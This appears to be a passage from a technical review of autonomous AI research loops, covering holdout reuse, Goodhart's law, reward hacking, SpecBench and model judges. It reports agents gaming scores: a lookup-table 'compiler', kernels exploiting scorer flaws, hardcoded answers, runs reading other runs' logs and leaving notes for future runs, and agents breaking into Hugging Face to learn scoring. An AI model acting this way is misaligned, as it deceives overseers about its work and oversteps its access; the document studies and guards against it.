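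One-bit answers also make it possible to bound the error in measured accuracy. With at most 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence for all seven together. With 258 examples, the same formula gives 21 points, which is too wide to be much use. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the original Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

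*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another approach, the reusable holdout. The analyst works freely on most of the data but can use the rest only by submitting results to be checked against it. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of checks, but with the square root of the number of results that need correcting. An analyst whose results usually hold up can therefore check a great many of them.

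### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real leaderboards have been much more reliable than the worst case suggests. Bertran and colleagues describe two studies from 2019. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. In the other, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public scores that entrants saw during over a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final scores on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

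One possible reason is that people and agents mostly try sensible, general ideas that take few words to describe. A strategy with a short description can't contain many facts about particular examples. Bertran and colleagues tested this by having one model summarise an agent's strategy in 32 tokens and a fresh agent rebuild it without the feedback data. The rebuilt version came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

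The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". The validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and failed on six of the other 64. A team that suspects a candidate of overfitting could run this reproduction test without using up any held-out data.

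Some apparent overfitting comes from poor measurement. Earlier work on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for AI agents, found that agents would have won medals 9–13 percentage points more often if their final entries had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the entry with the best test score probably owes some of that score to luck. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) kept the labels hidden, used the same data split for every candidate and scored candidates outside the agent's workspace. Its agent's average percentile on the leaderboards rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72, whereas overfitting should have lowered it. The paper concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the decline seen in earlier work, and that the agents had not memorised the data.

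*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, shows several competitions in which public and final scores diverged widely. In a contest to detect Higgs bosons (subatomic particles), the team leading the public leaderboard dropped to eighth on the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. A research loop does much the same by design, so the good record of human competitors may be too reassuring.

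Small test sets are also a concern when many people use them. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), in which coding agents wrote programs that play games. One was a dungeon game where each seed produces a different game. In 65 of 91 sessions, the agent's last test before finishing used only seeds it had already tried. The researchers then paused some sessions and continued two copies of each, one with the same validation games and one with new games.

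With Claude Fable 5, twelve pairs were started and nine finished, and in all nine the copy with new games produced the better program. The average gain on hidden games was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Two other models had no clear benefit. Opus 5 already scored close to perfect in most sessions, and some copies of Sonnet 5 never used the validation games. The benefit is therefore well supported for one model on one game, and a team can get it by replacing the feedback set occasionally.

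### AIDE²

AIDE², from Weco AI, uses separate scores to give feedback to research agents and to select among them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, contest-style optimisation and AI agent design. It sees a public score for each attempt and returns one solution per task when its budget runs out. The system then scores those solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade.

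In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the inner agent's code. The outer loop keeps the rewrite if it gets a higher grade than the version it would replace. Every version has the same budget.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score could have accepted them.

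The private data is held out only from the inner agent. The outer agent sees the grade of every earlier version that ran and uses it to plan the next one. The winning grade is also the highest of many noisy ones, and the acceptance rule required no minimum margin. To check that the gains were real, Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

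| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four benchmarks. It also clearly beat the hand-built agent on ALE-Bench, but its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. The WeatherBench 2 result is striking because none of the selection tasks involved forecasting or physics, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The version accepted at step 47 did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help everywhere.

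The final agent's code included a patch for a fault in one task's private scoring script, which had made every test case fail whenever any single one did. The patch was a legitimate repair, but part of the rise in the grade may have come from it instead of from better research. It also means that code under the loop's control could change how the private scoring ran, so an illegitimate patch could have raised the grade in the same way.

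Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking in writing faster kernels (small programs that run on a GPU), a kind of task that the loop had not used for selection. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a real model and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up, or crashed, in real training.

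The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one. The hand-built agent's rate was also 39%. There were 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the original agent's rate amounts to about 21 cases and the final version's to about 12.

No one knows what caused it. The seven accepted rewrites changed the agent's search method, memory and prompts, and the kernel test doesn't separate their effects. One plausible cause is a new reminder in the agent's prompts that private data will decide the score, with an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise. Selecting on private grades may also have favoured agents that take fewer shortcuts. The final agent also has a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but that rule is an unlikely explanation, because it never changed the agent's choice of solution when the researchers replayed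 it on the runs from the outside benchmarks.

The reward-hacking rate could also fall because an agent finds fewer speed-ups of any kind, since an agent that never made a kernel faster would have a rate of zero. The rate would be easier to interpret alongside the share of kernels that were faster in real training.

### Feedback, isolation and the final test

An agent needs enough feedback to find its mistakes, but not the answers. A failure report can include the input and the program's output but not the correct result. The labels should be on a machine or in a container that the agent can't read, and a separate process should return the score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues scored every candidate this way. If the feedback set is small, the loop can report only whether the candidate improved, and the agent can debug its code on separate training examples.

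Isolating an agent from other runs takes more than telling it not to look at them. While preparing the second study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the researchers discovered that a Codex run had read logs from the first study and a Claude run's unfinished solution through shared version history. Claude twice saved notes to "future runs on this repo" in a memory that lasts between sessions. No instruction had forbidden either behavior. The researchers threw out the affected second-study runs and repeated them. From then on, each run started in a new folder with no project history, logs or held-out data. They also recommend checking the agent's memory after every run.

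A held-out set has to contain enough of the rare cases that matter. One mistake changed the total by 0.5 when only two recordings weren't recitation, but would have changed it by 0.01 if there had been 100. If more examples aren't available, people can at least read the components of the score separately, so that one rare case doesn't decide the ranking.

It is safest to use a held-out set only once, after the search has ended and nobody can change the candidate. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which applies a research loop to chemistry, does this. *SoL-Pi* rejects any candidate that fails the final test, and the loop can't use the result to improve it. By contrast, *MAGNET* (2026), a system that trains specialised models, uses the same dataset to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. Its documentation warns that this risks overfitting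 and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

Choosing among several finalists requires a third set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained on 80% of their labelled data, held back 10% for feedback and 10% for choosing the final candidate, and reported results on a separate test set. Without a separate test set, the winner's score will be somewhat too high. If three finalists each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 107 examples, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 percentage points better than it is. With ten finalists, the overestimate is about 4.5 points. It will be smaller if the finalists make similar mistakes.

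A loop may run for months, so some teams need to check its progress on the held-out set before it ends. They can decide in advance how many checks to make and hide the results from the agent. Once a result has led someone to change the instructions, the score or the candidate, the examples used in that check belong in the feedback set, and the next check needs new ones.

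## Testing whether the score still follows the goal

A held-out set can show that a candidate would score just as well on new examples of the same kind, but not that the score measures the right thing. Suppose a shop wants its search page to help customers find products, and a research loop uses loading time as the proxy. The agent starts by removing duplicate database queries and compressing images, which customers welcome. Once it runs out of waste, the easiest way to speed up the page is to show fewer products. The score then keeps improving while the page gets worse, even if the timing is exact and the agent never sees the searches used to measure it.

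A change can raise the score with or without serving the goal, and the acceptance rule accepts both kinds. Early in a run, many of the available changes serve the goal. The loop gradually uses those up, so the changes it accepts later are more likely to raise only the score. A score that tracked the goal for the first 50 experiments may therefore track it poorly for the next 50.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

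*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus an unrelated error, so choosing the highest score also selects for a favourable error. If a team picks the best of 100 coding agents using 50 test tasks, the winner is probably good at programming but also happens to suit those 50 tasks. It is still likely to be a good choice, though not as good as its score suggests. The shrinkage formula for lucky training runs can correct the score if the team knows how large the errors usually are.

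Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes candidates outside the range in which the score and the goal moved together. Amazon's loop, for instance, raised the coherence of its book clusters until many of them were too small to use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour that doesn't show up in ordinary candidates.

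Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Software projects with high test coverage (the share of the code that runs during testing) may have fewer bugs partly because careful programmers write more tests. An agent told to raise coverage can write tests that run every line but check nothing, which raises coverage without removing any bugs.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that has its own aims and responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In a research loop, the agent can be the other party, as when coding agents wrote memorised answers into the Quran app's program.

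A larger test reduces the regressional error because the quirks of individual tasks average out. It does little about the other mechanisms, so a precise score on plenty of hidden data can still fail to follow the goal.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong. A proxy is hackable if there are two candidates, A and B, for which:

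$$\text{proxy}(B) > \text{proxy}(A) \quad\text{but}\quad \text{goal}(B) < \text{goal}(A)$$

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. Small changes in what the owner wants can make a proxy hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, counting clean rooms is not hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting scores the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

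Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any behavior, including random mixtures of actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviors as the goal does and those that give every behavior the same score. If the agent chooses from a finite list of behaviors, at least one other unhackable proxy always exists, but nothing guarantees that a team's own proxy is unhackable.

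The definition is strict, because one badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no loop would ever find it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't tell anyone whether optimising it will do good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts instead from a proxy that correlates with the goal under some existing behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, in this approach, the proxy is hackable if the behavior that maximises it serves the goal worse than the existing behavior did. For a research loop, the question is whether the highest-scoring candidate is worse than the version the loop started with, which a team can test even though it could never check every pair of candidates.

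### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well the goal is met as optimisation continues. They studied reward models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices to serve as proxies.

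The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to write higher-scoring answers. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the answers differ statistically from those of the original model. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, and the original model's gold reward set to zero, the gold reward *R* followed these curves:

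$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation raises the gold reward at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Under best-of-*n* sampling, the gold reward peaks when *d* is α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 in gold reward, the best of 100 gains 1.00, and the best of 10,000 gains 0.81. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold reward had begun to fall.

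Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because a higher score would then still mean a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it learned from. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors unrelated to the goal can also cause a fall if they are usually small but occasionally enormous. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large real gains, performance on the goal gets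 worse as the score rises among the top candidates. Bugs in a scoring script can produce such errors. If real improvements make a program 5% faster and a timing bug makes it look 100 times faster, the first candidate to trigger the bug will go to the top of the ranking.

Later work has confirmed that over-optimisation is widespread. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in reinforcement learning, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers. However, optimising a proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies when quality improves steadily, declines immediately,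 or declines and then recovers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data used to train the proxy. In their model, the gain in true reward can be at most about:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), further optimisation can't raise the limit, and more comparisons raise it very slowly. If *p* is 1 and data are the constraint, going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion only doubles the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, the predicted square-root-of-log relationship explained 97–99% of the variation.

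All these experiments measure the gap between one model and another, not the further gap between the gold model and what people want. The coefficients also don't apply to a mechanical metric such as a test suite. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

### SpecBench

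In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation in software. They gave coding agents 30 systems to write, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run as often as it liked. The researchers then ran a separate set of hidden tests on the finished program.

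The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests mostly combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, and the researchers' own version of each program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

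Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' version of the program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide to the gap (R² = 0.21). Some small programs had features that were hard to combine, while some large ones divided neatly into parts.

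Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. How the agent chose which version to work on next had no consistent effect on the gap. With Claude Code, the gap was 43–48 points whether the agent kept refining the latest version, always returned to the best one so far (the autoresearch rule) or explored several branches with AIDE. Codex had its largest gap under the autoresearch rule, whereas OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest under AIDE.

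More search did not close the gap either. The typical gap never reached zero, and the gap in the worst runs often grew. An agent can repair a failing test by patching one feature, without building the shared structure that features need to work together. Once the program passes nearly every visible test, the agent can gain little score by redesigning it.

### Whether the gap shows gaming

Zhao and colleagues write that a positive gap reflects an agent "gaming the proxy". Their own examples suggest several different causes.

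| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, as selected by AIDE | 97% | 0% | Looks up stored answers |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | Unfinished |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Features don't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | Accepts invalid programs |

The compiler in the first row is a clear case of gaming the score. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, but Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The same run had already produced a real 7,900-line compiler, which the search discarded because its visible score was lower.

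The SQL database is a real attempt, but its features don't work together. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, so the code that groups rows didn't handle columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call this the most common failure and say it isn't deliberate. They found that deliberate exploits were rare.

Tests that combine features are also harder to pass than single-feature tests. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations a test might put it in, independently of the others. The program would pass 95% of single-feature tests, 86% of tests that combine three features and 77% of those that combine five. In this example, ordinary bugs produce a gap of up to 18 points without any gaming of the tests.

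Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also points to limited ability, since they should be better at finding exploits. In another experiment, the researchers added combination tests to the visible set. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could connect the features once the score rewarded it. But that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the combinations were too difficult for the agents.

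The gap for Claude's C Compiler, in the last row, has a different cause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a large public test suite that contains only valid programs. The compiler handles valid programs well but accepts many invalid ones. The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the same public suite. If the compiler passed all of those 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

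The gap is therefore better evidence of incomplete software than of gaming. The hidden pass rate matters more than the gap, which can be misleadingly small: a program that fails every test has no gap. A loop that used only the visible tests would wrongly accept both a look-up table and a disjointed database. Keeping the test answers away from the agent would address the first problem, while the second needs combination tests, a smaller task or a stronger model.

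### What happens in longer loops

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included as an appendix to their paper, followed agents for 100 steps as they wrote faster GPU kernels. Like AIDE²'s kernel test, it compared speed in isolation with speed in real training. The gap between the success rates on these two measures rose from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Calling the whole gap hacking is again too broad, because improving a kernel that takes up 1% of training time can't make training more than about 1% faster. Even so, the later steps added many more apparent successes than real ones.

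In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about autoresearch. They ran loops based on Karpathy's code for 300 steps on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, training one to follow instructions, training one to solve mathematical problems, and improving the prompts for a fixed model. Each task had a score that guided the loop and a second measure of the same ability on different material. For the model trained from scratch, for example, the score was the error on text like its training data, and the second measure used other collections of text.

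The table gives the gain on the score, followed by the gain on the second measure. The gains on the second measure are approximate because most come from multiplying two averages that He and colleagues report. The random loop picked its edits from a fixed list that the language model had written at the start.

| Task | Random edits | Ordinary loop | Loop with regular checks and more varied edits |
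|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (nats per token) | 0.073 / 0.057 | 0.142 / 0.058 | 0.139 / 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.9 / 4.1 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Mathematical problems (points) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 11.7 / 4.4 | 11.5 / 8.5 |
| Prompts (points) | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.4 / 4.6 | 9.3 / 7.6 |

He et al. conclude that the ordinary loop overstated its gains by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. That ratio is hard to interpret by itself because the two measures are different tests, and nine points on one need not equal nine on the other. The comparison with random edits is more convincing. The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as random edits on the score, but only 2–23% more on the second measure. These percentages are rough, since each task had only three to five runs. The second measure did not fall below its starting level, so the loops did no harm on average, but much of their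 later work was wasted.

The agents' ideas also became less varied. The researchers sorted the accepted edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the learning rate or the data. On the instruction task, variety fell from the equivalent of about six equally common kinds to about three. This was easy to miss when skimming the changes, because the agent kept editing different lines of code. Encouraging more varied edits, without any checks on the second measure, raised the average share of the gain that carried over from 44% to 71%, so the narrowing was probably one reason some of the gain had not carried over.

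### A loop that changed its own target

An autonomous system can sometimes respond by itself when its score stops following the goal. Chen and colleagues highlight one such case in their survey, from *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026). The system, built at Amazon, spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model for a competition on reasoning puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code, and a separate agent used their results to write the research plan for the next round. The agents had their own development score, and the competition's public leaderboard provided an external one.

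| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents sharply raised the development score, mainly by improving the model's score on equation puzzles, its weakest area, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score hardly moved. When the system then gave equation puzzles less weight, the development score on those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the planning agent stopped asking for a higher development score and asked for changes that improved the leaderboard score, even if the development score fell. The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries, with 0.86 against the leader's 0.87.

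Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system, and Chen and colleagues call it the first observation in the field suggesting that a loop can escape a misleading evaluator. But the system's builders had already made the leaderboard authoritative in its fixed rules and instructed the agents to watch the difference between the two scores. The system did useful work in finding where the development score was failing and how to respond, but it didn't have to question its goal. The last rise on the leaderboard was only 0.01, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Since the leaderboard had guided every round, it was also no longer a held-out test.

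### Exploits of the scorer

Some candidates get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring program. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU kernels and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong, and Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

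Agents may also look for information about the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answer keys.

Fixing one flaw leaves any others in place, so a team also needs a check that doesn't share the scorer's code. For a kernel, the check could be a program that uses it to train a real model. An exploit of the original timer probably wouldn't work there.

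### Watching for divergence

The basic safeguard is a second measure of the intended goal, chosen before the loop starts. It should depend on the same ability as the score but have different weaknesses. For the shop's search page, it could be how often test customers find a product they were asked to look for. It can be slower and more expensive than the score because the loop doesn't need it for every candidate. The team should first check that the second measure responds to an improvement people already trust, since a measure that never changes would make every loop seem to have gone wrong.

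The team can then plot the gains on both measures against the number of candidates tried, starting from the original version. The two lines needn't have the same slope, particularly if the units differ. The warning sign is a change in how the lines move relative to each other, such as the score continuing to rise while the second measure levels off or falls. In an example from Wahi, a revised prompt raised the rate at which a model judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used vocabulary the judge was more likely to approve. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before, but a team waiting for the second measure to fall would have missed the problem.

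A scoring bug can produce a much larger gain than any real improvement, so someone should read the code of any candidate that improves far more than usual, or that scores better than should be possible, before the loop builds on it. Breaking the score into parts also helps. Most of Amazon's misleading gain in round 3 came from one type of puzzle, and the overall score did not show this. A run of accepted changes that all do much the same thing is a weaker sign of a problem, since the agent may have found a productive idea.

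Asking the agent to review its own work is not a reliable substitute. In the kernel study, when Zhao and colleagues showed the agent its history after every improvement and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark, the share of kernel tasks with only apparent gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. With the same review, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of programming-contest problems.

In a simple procedure from He and colleagues, the loop compared the two measures every ten steps and returned to the last acceptable version if the gap was too wide. They set the limit so that 80% of the gaps in the first 30 steps of an ordinary run fell within it. The agent learned that the loop had gone back but never saw the second measure's values. By itself, the procedure raised the share of the gain that carried over from 44% to 67% and reduced the gain on the score by about 5%. Combined with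 more varied edits, it raised the share to 79% and added only about 1.4% to the running time on the instruction task.

Going back to an earlier version is only a temporary fix if the score still has the same flaw. The team should undo the accepted changes one at a time to find out which ones caused the gap between the score and the second measure. If undoing a change lowers the score but not the second measure, the change probably raised the score without helping the goal. The team can then add the missing requirement as a limit, include the neglected cases in the tests or replace the metric. If it can't find a better metric, it should stop the loop and keep the last version on which the two measures agreed.

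Gao and colleagues' formula gives some theoretical support for replacing the proxy regularly. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same amount of reinforcement learning over *k* successive reward models, each trained on fresh feedback, adds β*d* log *k* to the gold reward. Replacing the proxy doesn't remove regressional error, though, and nobody has tested the formula on research loops.

The second measure becomes a target too if it influences enough decisions. He and colleagues kept a third test that no part of the loop used and ran it once at the end. The share of the gain that carried over to this third test was 0.03 to 0.05 lower than on the second measure, but the same was true of loops that had never used the second measure. Occasional checks that gave the agent almost no information seem to have done little damage. A team that shows the agent the values, or checks after every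 candidate, shouldn't expect the same result.

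## Using a language model as the judge

A script that only counts passed tests can't detect when a program looks up stored answers, as the C compiler in SpecBench did, but anyone who reads the code can. People can't read every candidate, so a team may have a language model read them instead.

A model judge can assess qualities that are hard to write as a formula. For example, it can assess whether an agent has made code more readable or only split it up to lower its complexity score. It can also compare a write-up with the results behind it, which people had to do in InnovationEval.

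### Spotting hardcoded answers

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how well model judges detect hardcoding. Coding agents worked on 154 hard programming problems in a folder that contained the tests and their answers, so they could easily copy the answers or edit the tests. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A model judge then read the problem and the finished program, and classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a "heuristic" that handles many of the tests without solving the general problem.

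On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every hardcoded program that human reviewers confirmed and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. But the two agents in this comparison hardcoded answers to these problems only four times, and a judge that misses half of such programs would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also read only the programs that some method had flagged and a sample of the rest, so they may have missed cases. On the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers, every judge made three or four mistakes, although many of those cases were debatable.

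The hidden tests added little. Three of Claude's programs passed all the visible and hidden tests using a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem, while some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. A judge that reads the code can recognise shortcuts that the tests miss, and can also recognise honest mistakes.

### Four forms of judging

| Form | What the judge returns | What it needs to see | Main weakness |
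|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A rating, such as 7 out of 10 | One candidate and a description of the scale | The judge may apply the scale inconsistently |
| Comparison | The better of two candidates | Both candidates, preferably in both orders | Both candidates may be bad |
| Rubric | Yes or no for each item on a list | One candidate and the list | The list may leave out something important |
| Investigation | Any of the above, after running code or checking files | The code, data and logs | It takes longer and uses more computing |

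A comparison suits a loop that must choose between a candidate and the version it would replace. With a rubric, the judge's answers are easier to check, because people can answer the same narrow questions, such as whether the program contains any answers from the test set. The score is usually the weighted share of rubric items that the judge marks as satisfied.

A judge can't assess evidence it doesn't have. A judge that saw only Sol's write-up in InnovationEval could not have detected that Sol had repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so that it doesn't have to make up a verdict.

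### Calibrating a judge against people

To find out how far to trust a judge, a team can have people label a sample of candidates and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose people label 300 candidates as good or bad, with these results:

| | Good, according to people | Bad, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Judge rejects | 20 | 70 | 90 |
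| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The judge's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, is the share of good candidates it passes (180 out of 200, or 0.9). Its specificity, or true-negative rate, is the share of bad candidates it rejects (70 out of 100, or 0.7). It passes 70% of all candidates, although only 67% are good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

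$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here that gives (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.4 / 0.6, which is about 67%. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, as they do exactly when 75% of candidates are good. This judge overstates the share of good candidates when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. If only 3% of candidates were good, the judge would still pass 32% of all candidates.

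The corrected rate is only as precise as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With human labels for 100 good and 100 bad candidates, the 95% confidence interval in this example is about 67% plus or minus 8 points, even if the judge assesses an unlimited number of other candidates. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 270 labels of each kind. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten candidates of each kind first, then concentrating on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

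The correction also applies only to the overall rate. It can't identify which 30 of the 210 passed candidates are bad, so a loop would still build on the bad ones. A loop that rarely finds real improvements needs a judge with very high specificity.

Another common measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between judge and people with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

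In the example, they agree on 83% of candidates. Chance agreement, given how often each accepts a candidate, would be 57%, so kappa is 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But kappa also depends on how common good candidates are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would fall to 0.11 if only 3% were good. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem.

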